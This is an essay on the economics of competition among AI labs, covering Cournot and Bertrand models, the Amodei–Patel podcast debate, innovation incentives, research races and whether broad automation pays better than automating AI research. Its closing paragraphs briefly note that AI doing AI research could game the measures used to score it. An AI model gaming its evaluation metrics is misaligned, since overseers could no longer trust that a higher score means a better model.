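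*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) analyses this choice for a lab that decides both how much to spend on training and how much to sell, but assumes that the lab is a monopoly. A lab with rivals could gain or lose many customers by being slightly ahead or behind. Patel similarly said that extra computing would be worth buying if a competitor was buying it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* accepts that returns diminish but rejects Amodei's conclusion. It argues that a lab that really had AI as capable as a genius should find many profitable uses for more of it, and could ask investors to cover the loss in the meantime.

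### Why three labs might not compete their profits away

Patel also asked why there would be any profits to divide. Amodei answered that a small number of firms reach a Cournot equilibrium. In Cournot competition, each lab chooses how much to sell, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total. Selling more lowers the price of everything a lab sells, so each lab limits how much it sells. This differs from Bertrand competition, where a lab can win all the customers with a tiny price cut.

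Suppose the price is P = a − bQ. Here Q is the total amount sold, a is the price at which customers stop buying, and b is how fast the price falls as sales rise. There are n labs, each with marginal cost c. If one lab sells q and the others together sell R, its profit is:

(a − b(q + R) − c) × q

The lab does best when selling slightly more would add nothing to its profit, which happens when a − bR − 2bq − c = 0. If the labs are all alike, the others together sell R = (n − 1)q. Substituting this gives:

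- Sales per lab: q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1))
- Price: P = (a + nc) / (n + 1)
- Profit per lab: (a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²)

For example, suppose a task costs $2 to perform, the most anyone will pay is $10, and each $1 cut in price increases sales by a billion tasks a year. Then a = 10, b = 1 and c = 2.

| Number of labs | Price per task | Total tasks sold | Profit per lab | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
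| 1 | $6.00 | 4 billion | $16 billion | 67% |
| 3 | $4.00 | 6 billion | $4 billion | 50% |
| 10 | $2.73 | 7.3 billion | $0.5 billion | 27% |

With three labs, each sells 2 billion tasks. If one of them sold 2.5 billion, the price would fall to $3.50. If it sold only 1.5 billion, the price would rise to $4.50. Its profit would fall to $3.75 billion either way, so no lab has a reason to change how much it sells. Customers would have bought 8 billion tasks at $2, so at the higher price, 2 billion tasks are done by people or not at all.

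The table shows profits before the cost of developing models. If development costs each lab $3 billion a year, three labs keep $1 billion each. If a fourth lab joined, the price would fall to $3.60 and each lab would earn $2.56 billion before development costs, which is less than the $3 billion it spends. The fourth lab therefore stays out, and the other three keep their profits. Amodei described the same problem for a newcomer with $100 billion to spend, who would have to match the established labs' skills as well as their money. Patel added that the newcomer would do this "only to decrease the profit." The OECD expects barriers like these to grow, because a few firms control much of the computing power, data and skills that labs need.

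If the market doubled while development still cost $3 billion, five labs could cover their costs. So three labs can keep healthy profits in a growing market only if the cost of developing a competitive model grows too.

Cournot competition also makes research more profitable than Bertrand competition between equal labs does. If one of the three labs finds a way to cut its cost per task from $2 to $1, its profit rises from $4 billion to about $7.6 billion. Once the other two copy the method, its profit falls to about $5.1 billion, still more than before. Under Bertrand competition, the lab would lose the whole gain as soon as its rivals copied the method.

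However, the number of labs doesn't fully explain today's prices. In this theory, n equal labs each have a gross margin of 1/(n × e), where e is the percentage by which total sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that e is just above one in the short run. If this is true of the whole market, three equal labs should have gross margins of slightly under a third, far below Anthropic's 85%. Either customers are less sensitive to price than estimated, or something else is keeping prices up.

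### What happens when labs set prices

Kreps and Scheinkman (1983) showed in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* that firms that set prices can still end up with the Cournot result if they have to choose their capacity first. This is relevant to AI labs because they publish a price and let customers decide how much to buy, which seems closer to Bertrand competition.

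In their theory, two firms build capacity, see how much the other has built, and then set prices. With the numbers above, each lab would build capacity for 2.67 billion tasks and charge $4.67. A lab that cut its price to $4.66 would gain nothing, because it couldn't serve any more customers. Neither lab builds more, because each knows that extra capacity would lower the price of everything it sells. If each lab had enough capacity for the whole market, the price would fall to the cost of running that capacity. At some levels in between, no single price is stable, and the labs vary their prices unpredictably.

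Kreps and Scheinkman found that the Cournot result holds even if capacity is cheap and most of a firm's costs come later, when it serves customers, as long as each extra unit of capacity costs something. But the result depends on which customers go to the more expensive firm when the cheaper one is full. Roerade writes in a thesis that Davidson and Deneckere (1986) found that competition tends to be fiercer than in the Cournot result.

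Kreps and Scheinkman also assumed that firms know what demand will be. Colleagues suggested that uncertain demand would change the result dramatically, and they left the question open. It matters a great deal for AI labs, which Amodei says face a "hellish demand prediction problem". Kreps and Scheinkman thought it "witless to argue in the abstract" about whether Cournot or Bertrand was right, because the answer depends on the details of each industry.

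Inference fits their theory fairly well while computing is scarce. Labs order computing a year or two ahead, and a lab with no spare chips can't gain much by undercutting its rivals. But labs can also move chips from research to customers, which the theory doesn't allow for. In the example with three labs, each serves 2 billion tasks a year. Suppose each also uses the same amount of computing for research. If they all stopped doing research, each could serve 4 billion tasks, and any two of them could serve the 8 billion that customers would buy at $2. A price cut could then win a rival's customers, and the price would fall towards $2. So the labs' margins last only while they value research more than the extra sales.

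If computing becomes plentiful, as Narayanan and Kapur expect, the labs won't have to give up research to start a price war. Even while computing is scarce, the labs may not get all the benefit of the scarcity. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think much of it goes to Nvidia, TSMC and the makers of memory chips. But the labs may be able to keep computing scarce for everyone else. In a later interview, Patel and Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed the possibility that two labs will soon control most of the world's computing, partly by outbidding other buyers. With two labs instead of three, the Cournot price in the example would rise from $4 to $4.67.

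### How much the models differ

Labs can also avoid the Bertrand result without capacity limits if their models differ enough. Amodei said that Claude, GPT and Gemini have different styles and are good at different things, even different kinds of coding.

Tsoy uses a version of Cournot competition in which a single number measures how similar the products are. The table applies this model to the three-lab example and adds the case where labs set prices and have unlimited capacity. "Half-substitutes" means that a rival's sale lowers a lab's price half as much as one of the lab's own sales does.

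| Models are | Price when labs choose quantities | Price when labs set prices |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Half-substitutes | $4.67 | $4.00 |
| Unrelated | $6.00 | $6.00 |

When labs set prices, making the models half-substitutes raises the price from $2 to $4, the same as the Cournot price for identical models. So the labs can keep some profit if either computing is limited or their models differ. *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* (Yin and Ng, 1997) covers the case where both are true, by extending Kreps and Scheinkman's result to two firms with different products.

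Brookings describes the labs as "oligopolists producing commodity products", which would put them in the top row of the table. But buyers' behaviour suggests that the models aren't interchangeable yet. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model dominates across uses. They also found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, but account for less than 30% of tokens. The blogger whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, concludes that buyers care about much more than measured intelligence. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that customers tend to use closed models for valuable tasks and open ones for large volumes of cheaper work.

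Some differences between models protect profits better than others. Some customers might prefer Claude's style while others prefer GPT's, and this could last even if neither model improved. But if everyone agrees that one model is better, its owner can charge more only until a rival catches up. Zhang and colleagues found that how long a frontier model keeps its share of use depends on the task. Its share of translation doesn't decline, and its share of role-play takes seven months to halve. But its share of programming, which makes up half of the classified use on OpenRouter, halves in nine weeks. In coding at least, many customers seem to switch to whichever model is currently best.

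Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that apps commonly use several models at once. Fradkin takes this as a sign that the models have different strengths and that labs can therefore keep some power over prices, though it might only show that switching is easy.

Competition probably affects some customers' prices more than others. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts that customers who get little value from AI will switch to cheap open models, while those who get the most will stay with premium ones. Premium labs should then cut prices for the customers in between, who are most likely to leave. A lab could lose much of its volume and still earn good margins on demanding work.

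### Whether profits require endless progress

Patel's main objection was that a lab's margin depends on how much better its model is than the alternative. If so, labs can stay profitable only by improving their models forever. Amodei disagreed, and pointed out that cloud companies earn decent margins even though their services are very similar.

Cloud computing isn't a very reassuring comparison, though, because a lab that only sells access to a model has nothing like the contracts and exit charges that protect cloud companies. Amodei also imagines a future in which training costs level off but labs still find better methods and train new models. He didn't explain what would keep prices up if the improvements stopped and computing was plentiful, except that customers might still prefer different models.

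Garicano and Saa-Requejo think that even continued progress wouldn't make the labs very profitable. They expect each lab to put every dollar it earns into the next training run, because its rivals will catch up if it slows down. They give the example of EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent all its revenue from the scanner on staying ahead, and needed rescuing by 1980. AI labs could lose their profits in the same way even under Cournot competition. If the three labs in the Cournot example each raised their research budgets from $3 billion to $4 billion to keep up with one another, they would still have gross margins of 50%, but no profit.

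The economist Brad DeLong also expects AI labs to earn as little as airlines. But in *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, he points out a weakness in the argument that labs can't escape the cost of retraining. Labs have to replace their models every few months only if the new ones are much better. In that case, a few labs should be able to charge more for them, or sell them for work that AI couldn't do before. DeLong admits that he assumes models are a commodity without showing it, and that he once wrongly doubted that Google and Facebook would become so profitable.

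Another economist, Noah Smith, has moved closer to Amodei's view. He too used to wonder whether AI would end up like the airlines, but in a spring 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, he thought that Anthropic and OpenAI might dominate. One of his reasons is that some customers need a model at least as good as their opponent's. A bank can't safely switch to a cheaper, six-month-old model if hackers have the newest one. Smith expects something similar in financial trading and litigation. These customers would pay a lot for a slightly better model, but he accepts that slower progress could let other labs catch up and reduce margins.

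### If AI can build AI

Amodei himself raised the counter-argument that if AI models can produce new AI models, the ability to make them could spread through the whole economy. He conceded that there might then be "no moat around anything at all", but said this would turn every industry into a commodity business, not just AI. He also thought it would happen long after AI reached the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center".

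Patel suspected that AI would be affected sooner than everything else. He argued that AI research depends unusually heavily on raw intelligence, which would be abundant by then, and that its ideas already spread faster than those of almost any other technology. Amodei replied that parts of AI research aren't speeding up as quickly as coding, and that once AI is building its successors, the whole economy will move at about the same pace.

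This is hard to reconcile with what he said earlier in the interview. To explain why AI wouldn't bring in trillions of dollars immediately, he said that a new drug would still have to be manufactured and approved by regulators, however clever the AI that discovered it. A better way of training models faces fewer of these delays, so labs could lose their advantage in knowledge years before drug companies lost theirs.

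But a newcomer would still have to pay for computing, which may account for around two-thirds of Anthropic's research spending. If AI made expertise free and nothing else changed, developing a model in the example would cost $2 billion a year instead of $3 billion. There would be room for a fourth lab, but the price would fall only from $4 to $3.60. If AI also found much cheaper ways to train models, so that development cost $1 billion a year, there would be room for seven labs. The price would then be $3, and none of them would make a profit.

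Automated research could also leave fewer labs. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* accepts most of Amodei's account of profits but warns that he may be wrong to rule out a monopoly. Labs that were behind could once catch up by copying ideas and training on the leader's outputs. Now Anthropic uses Claude Code to build Claude, and new models arrive so quickly that a lab six months behind may be three generations behind instead of one. If only one lab survived rather than three, the price in the example would rise to $6, and customers would automate 4 billion tasks a year instead of 6 billion.

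## The case that competition strengthens the incentive to do research

A lab that earns no profit today because of competition may still have a strong reason to do research. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm can earn if it invests in research, minus the profit it would earn if it didn't. A lab's current profit matters only if it affects that difference.

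Suppose a new model costs $2 billion to develop and is obsolete after a year. The table shows what labs in three positions would earn that year, before subtracting the development cost.

| Lab's position | Profit with the new model | Profit without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns nothing now, but would pull ahead | $3 billion | Nothing | $3 billion |
| Earns $10 billion now, and no rival threatens it | $11 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
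| Earns $10 billion now, but will lose its customers unless it improves | $10 billion | Nothing | $10 billion |

The first and third labs should develop the model, but the second shouldn't, even though it could easily afford to. A price war puts labs in the first lab's position, and rivals with improving models put them in the third's. Competition could therefore lead to more research even while it lowers prices.

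### Arrow's comparison

The economist Kenneth Arrow compared the incentives of a monopoly and a competitive industry in a 1962 paper, *Allocation of Resources for Invention*. His argument applies to the market from the Cournot example, where demand is P = 10 − Q and Q is measured in billions of tasks a year. Suppose a new method cuts the cost of a task from $2 to $1.

A monopolist with marginal cost c maximises its profit by selling (10 − c)/2 billion tasks, which earns it ((10 − c)/2)² billion dollars a year. Reducing c from $2 to $1 raises this profit from $16 billion to $20.25 billion, so the method is worth $4.25 billion a year to the monopolist.

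Now suppose several labs with identical models have cut their prices to $2. They sell 8 billion tasks and make no profit. If one lab invents the method and nobody else can use it, that lab would like to charge $5.50, but its rivals can still sell at $2. So it charges just under $2, serves the whole market and earns $1 on each of 8 billion tasks. It gains $8 billion a year, nearly twice as much as the monopolist.

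The monopolist gains less because most of its new profit replaces profit it already had, which economists call the replacement effect. It also sells only about half as many tasks, so saving $1 on each adds up to about half as much. Arrow showed that the competitive inventor gains more than the monopolist however large the cost cut. Even the competitive inventor gains slightly less than society could, since customers would be $8.5 billion a year better off if the price fell to $1 straight away.

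Arrow deliberately ignored copying. If every rival copies the method at once, the price falls to $1 and the inventor gains nothing. If they copy it after six months, the inventor gains $4 billion in total. A monopolist has no rivals to copy it, so it gains $4.25 billion a year for as long as the method is useful. In this example, competition therefore gives the stronger incentive only if the inventor stays ahead for more than 53% of the method's useful life. If something better replaces the method after a year, the inventor needs a lead of just over six months.

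The kind of competition matters too. The next table adds the three labs from the Cournot example.

| Inventor's extra profit, $ billion a year | Only the inventor uses the method | Rivals pay $1 per task to use it | Rivals copy it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 4.25 | No rivals | No rivals |
| One of three Cournot labs | 3.56 | 7.06 | 1.06 |
| One of several labs in a price war | 8.00 | 8.00 | 0 |

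A Cournot lab that keeps the method to itself gains less than a monopolist, because its rivals still do most of the tasks at the old cost. Licensing solves this problem, but Arrow explained that ideas are difficult to sell because buyers can't tell what an idea is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. A buyer might also pass it on. Labs that rely on secrecy are therefore more likely to be in the first or third column.

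Gilbert reaches a similar conclusion from the wider literature. More competition usually strengthens the incentive to innovate when inventors have exclusive rights and usually weakens it when they don't, though there are important exceptions in both cases. Gilbert also finds modest evidence that large firms gain more from methods that cut costs, because they can apply them to more output. A method that cut Anthropic's cost of serving customers by 10% would have saved it $240 million in the first half of 2026. The same method would have saved a lab a tenth of its size $24 million.

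### Charging for a better model

Labs also do research to make their models better, and a lab with the best model can charge for its advantage. Suppose labs A and B both have a marginal cost of $2 per task. Users value a task at $10 when A's model does it and at $9 when B's does. B can't cut its price below $2 without losing money, and at that price its users are $7 better off. A can therefore charge just under $3 and win all the customers. If A improves its model so that users value a task done by it at $12, it can charge just under $5.

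With a billion tasks a year, the improvement raises A's profit from $1 billion to $3 billion a year until B catches up. If the improvement cost $800 million, it would be worthwhile if A kept this advantage for six months, which would bring in an extra $1 billion, but not if B caught up after four months.

A monopolist would also gain $2 billion a year from the improvement, because it could charge $12 instead of $10. So Arrow's ranking doesn't automatically apply to better products. It can reverse, because a monopolist can sell the old and new products side by side and charge the most demanding customers more. *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that, in one model of this kind, the monopolist has the stronger incentive whenever the new product is better.

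He, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, apply the logic of quality leadership to AI. In their theory, workers can solve problems up to a certain difficulty, and an AI model raises everyone below its own level to that level. Two labs choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. If the models are equal, the price falls to marginal cost. If one is better, its owner takes the whole market, and can charge at most:

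marginal cost + the leader's capability − the follower's capability

The price can be lower if even a monopolist wouldn't charge that much. He and colleagues show that a tie is unstable whenever a small lead would bring in more than it costs. For example, suppose 100 million workers subscribe, and an improvement makes the model worth $1 a year more to each of them. A lab that was earning nothing while tied can then charge almost $100 million a year more in total, so it should make the improvement if doing so costs less than that.

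But the lab that falls behind sells nothing and can't recover what it spent. He and colleagues conclude that competition tends to end in monopoly. So a strong incentive to break a tie doesn't mean that both labs will keep investing.

The theory probably exaggerates how completely the winner takes the market. It assumes that AI only assists workers and that all less skilled workers benefit equally from a better model, so a lab never gains from selling a second, cheaper model alongside its best one. But Anthropic sells Sonnet alongside Fable. Real customers evidently differ more than the theory allows, which gives a lab with the second-best model some chance of earning money. The theory also doesn't model time, so it can't show whether a lead lasts long enough to recover its cost.

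Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, studies AI tools that help people show their ability, for example by writing cover letters. As in Stiglitz's analysis, a second provider may decide not to develop an identical tool because a price war would follow. Vaccari also considers two providers that already have the same basic tool and can pay to improve it. Either could profit from a small improvement if the other made none, but both would lose money if they paid for the same improvement. In the outcome Vaccari describes, one provider improves its tool and charges for the advantage, while the other keeps its old tool and sells nothing.

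The improvement isn't always good for society. When weaker applicants can write better letters, stronger applicants must write even better ones to stand out. In one of Vaccari's examples, the provider that makes the improvement profits, but the effort and computing that go into applications cost about 3% more, and employers learn nothing new. This result depends on customers using AI to compete with one another, so it applies to cover letters much more than to settling invoices.

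### Why future profits still matter

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that perfect competition isn't the best system for encouraging progress. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) summarises his view that innovation requires the temporary monopolies and unusually high profits that firms get by pioneering new products and processes.

Shapiro (2012) argues in *Competition and Innovation* that Schumpeter and Arrow disagree less than they seem to. Arrow's inventor earns no profit before the invention but does afterwards, because nobody else can use the method. Shapiro separates two things that encourage innovation. One is contestability, which is how much profitable business a firm can win or protect by offering customers something better. The other is appropriability, which is how much of an innovation's benefit the innovator can capture. Both are high in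 a market where customers switch easily but rivals can't copy. If rivals can copy quickly, easy switching doesn't help the innovator much, because it soon has nothing better to offer.

The market for AI models seems highly contestable, at least among customers who buy through marketplaces. Zhang and colleagues estimate that competition from improving rivals would by itself reduce a frontier model's share on OpenRouter by about 94% in a year, which accounts for most of the decline they measured. A developer that doesn't improve its models therefore stands to lose a lot of business, and one that releases a better model can win a lot.

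Appropriability, meaning a lab's ability to profit from its own research, is harder to judge. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argued in 2024 that neither secrecy nor patents would keep innovative newcomers out for long. They expected leading firms to protect themselves instead by controlling things that newcomers need, such as computing power and data. This would let a lab profit from an idea even after others had learned it. But a lab protected this way also risks less if it stops innovating, and Azoulay and colleagues worried that the result would be a few dominant firms and less innovation.

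Schumpeter also thought that large, established firms were better able to pay for research. Shapiro considers this much less important today because firms can raise money from investors. OpenAI spent far more than its revenue in 2025, so a lab doesn't need to pay for research out of current profits. But investors need to expect profits eventually, so they would have little reason to fund research that every rival could copy at once.

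Even if rivals don't copy an improvement, they can weaken the incentive to develop it by taking part of the market. Suppose the improvement makes customers willing to pay $1 more per task. A lab that does a billion tasks a year gains up to $1 billion a year. If rivals take half of those tasks, the lab gains up to $500 million, but the improvement costs just as much to develop.

*Power Couple* (Gui and Dai, 2026) includes competition between two AI developers in a theory mainly about AI and renewable energy. The developers choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. Sharing the market gives each developer less to gain from a better model, and price competition also makes revenue rise more slowly as both models improve. The developers therefore become more sensitive to the cost of energy.

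How much this matters depends on how valuable the market is. In Gui and Dai's simulations, a small market supports only one developer. In a medium-sized market, energy costs influence how capable a model at least one of the two developers builds. In a large enough market, both develop frontier models regardless of energy costs. For one set of assumptions, this happens once the market potential reaches $170.5 billion. Gui and Dai call this plausible because investment in AI in the United States reached about $286 billion in 2025. But investors may spend more than customers will ever pay, so the comparison doesn't show that the market is large enough. The theory also covers only a single period and caps capability, so it doesn't account for one lab overtaking another.

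### Protecting existing profits

Arrow assumed that no one else could make the invention before the monopolist did. Gilbert and Newbery (1982) dropped this assumption and got almost the opposite result.

Suppose the monopolist in the first example knows that a newcomer will patent the $1 method if it doesn't do so first. If the newcomer gets the patent, it will charge just under $2, and the monopolist's $16 billion profit will disappear. If the monopolist gets the patent, it will earn $20.25 billion. The patent is therefore worth $20.25 billion a year to the monopolist, instead of the $4.25 billion it would be worth without the threat of a newcomer. The newcomer would earn only $8 billion with the same patent, so the monopolist can afford to outspend it.

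The same thing happens with better models. Suppose only one of labs A and B can make the improvement that raises its model's value to $12. If A makes it, A earns $3 billion a year. If B makes it, B can charge just under $4, because users can still get A's model, which is worth $10 to them, for $2. B then earns $2 billion a year, and A earns nothing. The advance is therefore worth $3 billion a year to A, the leader, and $2 billion to B, the follower.

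Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on the strong assumptions that the biggest spender wins the race and that its patent keeps everyone else out. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) adds that the winner must be unable to sell the patent. Otherwise, a newcomer that is better at research will win and can sell the patent to the monopolist. In the example, the two firms would have an extra $12.25 billion a year to share if they made this deal instead of competing.

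Uncertainty about research can also reverse the result. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) found that an established firm then invests less than a challenger. Succeeding a month earlier gives either firm an extra month of profit from the new product, but the established firm loses a month of profit from the old one. Gilbert points out that this holds most clearly when the new product makes the old one obsolete. If the old product remains a close substitute, the established firm may invest more than twice as much as the challenger.

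AI labs don't fit Gilbert and Newbery's assumptions well, because a single patent wouldn't keep other labs out of the market. But the replacement effect is probably weak for them too. If a frontier model would lose 94% of its share in a year anyway, a lab gives up little by replacing it. So the leading labs have some of a monopolist's incentive to defend their profits, but little incentive to delay new models.

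### When labs race

If several labs compete for the same advance, they may spend more on research than is good for society. Suppose a research programme costs $1.5 billion and has a 50% chance of success, and the first lab to succeed earns $8 billion from a one-year lead. If several succeed, the winner is random.

| Labs in the race | Chance that at least one succeeds | Each lab's expected earnings | Expected value added by the last lab |
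|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $4.00 billion | $4.00 billion |
| 2 | 75% | $3.00 billion | $2.00 billion |
| 3 | 88% | $2.33 billion | $1.00 billion |
| 4 | 94% | $1.88 billion | $0.50 billion |
| 5 | 97% | $1.55 billion | $0.25 billion |
| 6 | 98% | $1.31 billion | $0.13 billion |

Five labs will join, because each expects to earn slightly more than the $1.5 billion it spends. If the advance is worth $8 billion to society, two labs would be enough. The other three spend $4.5 billion and add only $1.75 billion of expected value. Most of the money they hope to win would otherwise go to another lab.

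Together, the five labs spend $7.5 billion on research and expect to earn $7.75 billion from it. An industry can therefore do a great deal of research and make almost no profit from it, so low profits, even after subtracting research spending, aren't good evidence that labs have little incentive to do research.

Whether five labs are too many depends on how much society gains after the race, since customers may benefit for years once rivals have copied the advance. If the advance is worth $50 billion to society, the fifth lab adds $1.56 billion of expected value for the $1.5 billion it spends, and five is the right number.

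Zhang and colleagues estimate that labs in the AI race invest too little, because a small improvement in a model's capability is worth 17% more to society than to the lab that makes it. However, the estimate uses only OpenRouter data and assumes that rivals don't change their plans in response to such an improvement. If one lab's spending forces all the others to spend more, the race could be more wasteful than the estimate suggests.

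Research races don't always stay close. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* divides earlier theories into two groups. In the first, past research doesn't affect a firm's chance of success today, so no firm can pull ahead and they all keep competing. In the second, the outcome of research is certain, and even a tiny advantage makes rivals give up, because they know they can't win. The leader can then behave like a monopolist. Gilbert compares the leader to a sailing boat that only has to block the wind of the boats behind it.

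AI research is uncertain, which makes it harder for a leader to deter rivals. Gilbert also reports that when experience makes research more productive, a leader may relax and rely on what it already knows while followers work harder to catch up. But Korinek and Vipra warned that automated research could make a lead harder to overcome. Rivals might then give up, and the leader would lose the competition that gave it a strong incentive to do research.

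A close race gives labs a reason to automate research as well as to spend more on it. In the example with better models, A earns about $167 million more for each month that it has the $12 model. If AI lets A finish the model a month sooner and B doesn't speed up, A gains that extra month. If both labs speed up equally, the length of A's lead doesn't change. But A would lose a month if only B automated, so both labs might automate even if neither expected higher profits.

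### The inverted U

Competition might encourage research up to a point and discourage it after that. *Competition and Innovation*, a 2005 paper by Aghion and co-authors, proposed this inverted-U relationship and argued that it arises because competition affects leaders and followers differently.

Suppose two labs are either level or one step apart, and the one behind has to catch up before it can overtake. The table uses made-up yearly profits.

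| $ billion a year | Mild price competition | Fierce price competition |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab's profit when they are level | 4 | 0 |
| Profit of a lab that is one step ahead | 5 | 5 |
| Profit of a lab that is one step behind | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from pulling ahead | 1 | 5 |
| Gain from catching up | 4 | 0 |

Fierce competition gives evenly matched labs a much stronger reason to pull ahead. But it removes the immediate reward for catching up, because a lab that caught up would end up in a price war. Making mild competition fiercer mostly encourages evenly matched labs to innovate. If competition is already fierce, though, one lab soon pulls ahead and the other has little reason to follow. The industry then spends more of its time with one lab behind, and total innovation can fall.

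Aghion and co-authors tested this on listed British companies between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low profit margins were. Innovation was highest at an intermediate level of competition. But Hashmi (2013) repeated the exercise with American manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation.

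Shapiro objects to how the theory defines competition. He argues that in this and similar theories, "more competition" usually means that rivals can copy an innovator more completely, so it isn't surprising that too much of it discourages research. But two labs with different secret methods could compete fiercely on price without being able to copy each other. Shapiro also warns against judging competition by the current state of a market. Successful innovators often end up with high margins and large market shares, so an industry could look uncompetitive because its firms had competed hard to innovate.

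Shapiro thinks the evidence strongly supports the view that competition encourages innovation. Gilbert is more cautious: he finds some evidence that competitive markets produce more new products, and little evidence that monopolies do.

The leading AI labs have similar models, which puts them close to the top row of the table. If that is right, lower prices should make them more eager to pull ahead. The theory is more worrying for labs further behind, but it may exaggerate their problem by assuming they have to catch up with the leader before they can overtake it. In the example with better models, B could earn $2 billion a year by going straight from a $9 model to a $12 one while A's was still worth $10.

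## The case that broad automation pays better than automating research

A lab can have a strong incentive to improve its models and still earn more by adapting them to ordinary jobs. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued this in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. They were responding to the heads of three leading labs, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, who had all presented faster research as a main benefit of AI.

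Erdil and Barnett accept that an AI that could only do research would be very valuable, and would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth. But they think automating all other work would be worth more. In their view, research contributes less to growth than people assume, and the firms that pay for it capture little of that contribution. They also think that an AI able to take over a researcher's whole job could already do most other jobs.

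### How much research adds to growth

US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The table splits this growth by source, using Erdil and Barnett's figures. The row for everything else is the remainder.

| Source of growth in output per hour | Percentage points a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Research funded by private firms | 0.2 | about 10% |
| Publicly funded research | 0.2 | about 10% |
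| More equipment and other capital per worker | about 0.95 | about 50% |
| Everything else, such as better management and learning on the job | about 0.55 | about 30% |

The figure for private research comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the one for public research is based on an estimate by the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens. All research together explains about a fifth of the growth. Over the 34 years, private research raised output per hour by about 7%, while all sources of growth together raised it by about 90%. The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private research, the same five-to-one ratio as their contributions to growth.

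Erdil and Barnett also compare output elasticities. An input's output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when that input increases by 1%.

| Input | Output elasticity | Extra output if the input doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Labour in general | 0.6 | 52% |
| Research, on favourable assumptions | 0.3 | 23% |
| Research, on Erdil and Barnett's estimate | about 0.12 | 9% |

The favourable estimate assumes that research causes all the growth that extra labour and capital can't explain. Even then, doubling research would raise output less than half as much as doubling labour. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so ordinary work is a far bigger market. Erdil and Barnett expect that if AI did that work, the much larger economy would reinvest its output and learn from experience. It might eventually grow at least ten times as fast as today's.

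However, elasticities compare equal percentage increases, which cost very different amounts. The wages that would add 1% to labour in general could instead add 20% to research labour. Even with the lowest elasticity in the table, the extra research would eventually raise output by about 2.2%, while the extra labour would raise it by 0.6%. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of research, because researchers also need laboratories and equipment. But it suggests that AI workers might do more for the economy as researchers while they are scarce. They would add more in ordinary work once there are enough of them to expand every kind of work.

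A lab can't charge for all of that value, though. Suppose an AI researcher at a drug company makes discoveries worth $1 million a year, of which the company keeps $200,000 and everyone else gets the rest. The company will pay at most $200,000 a year for the AI. A lab could charge more for an AI accountant that saved a firm $250,000 a year in wages, even though the accountant did less for society. So Erdil and Barnett's figures support their advice to labs better than they support the claim that AI would do the most good in ordinary work.

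The figures are averages over every industry and more than three decades, and they measure output rather than profit, so they also don't give the return on any one lab's next research project. In an earlier example, a lab with a slightly better model took $500 million of profit from its rivals but made customers only $50 million better off. That project would barely affect growth statistics, but the lab would be right to pay for it.

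Erdil and Barnett's advice also covers only the choice between kinds of product to sell. They think labs will earn more from agents that browse the web, operate office software and do standard office work than from brilliant reasoning models that help researchers in fields like biology and medicine. A lab that uses AI to improve its own models doesn't need a customer for that research. They treat this case separately, and doubt that AI research could keep accelerating for long without more computing power for experiments.

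### Which work AI takes over first

Erdil and Barnett argue that research takes more than the abstract reasoning that AI models are good at. They looked at the 14 tasks listed for medical scientists in O*NET, a survey of the tasks involved in American occupations, and judged that only six can be done with abstract reasoning alone. Those six include writing articles and applying for grants, but only one of the five most important tasks. The other four important tasks include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

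They then had the AI model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, with similar results. To do all of this work, an AI would have to operate equipment, coordinate with colleagues and manage long projects. They reasoned that by the time it could, AI would already have automated a large share of ordinary jobs.

But medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, who work mostly on computers and rarely handle toxic materials. Labs also have other reasons to automate AI research early. They understand the work, and have years of their own code and experiments to train AI on. AI researchers are so well paid that replacing them could be worthwhile even while AI is expensive to run. Few laws require a person to do the job. Mistakes also matter less than in surgery, because one good idea can make up for many failed experiments.

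Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei, adds that progress in AI research is unusually easy to check. For example, a computer can score how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he argues that AI could therefore become excellent at AI research while still worse than people at almost everything else. He says GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but can't do his video editor's job.

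One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the difficulty lies in finding a measure that AI can't game. Patel answered that real advances show up on many measures at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed to improve translation but also proved good at generating images. This answer is reasonable for large advances, but many improvements are small, and people may still have to notice when a higher score no longer means a better model.

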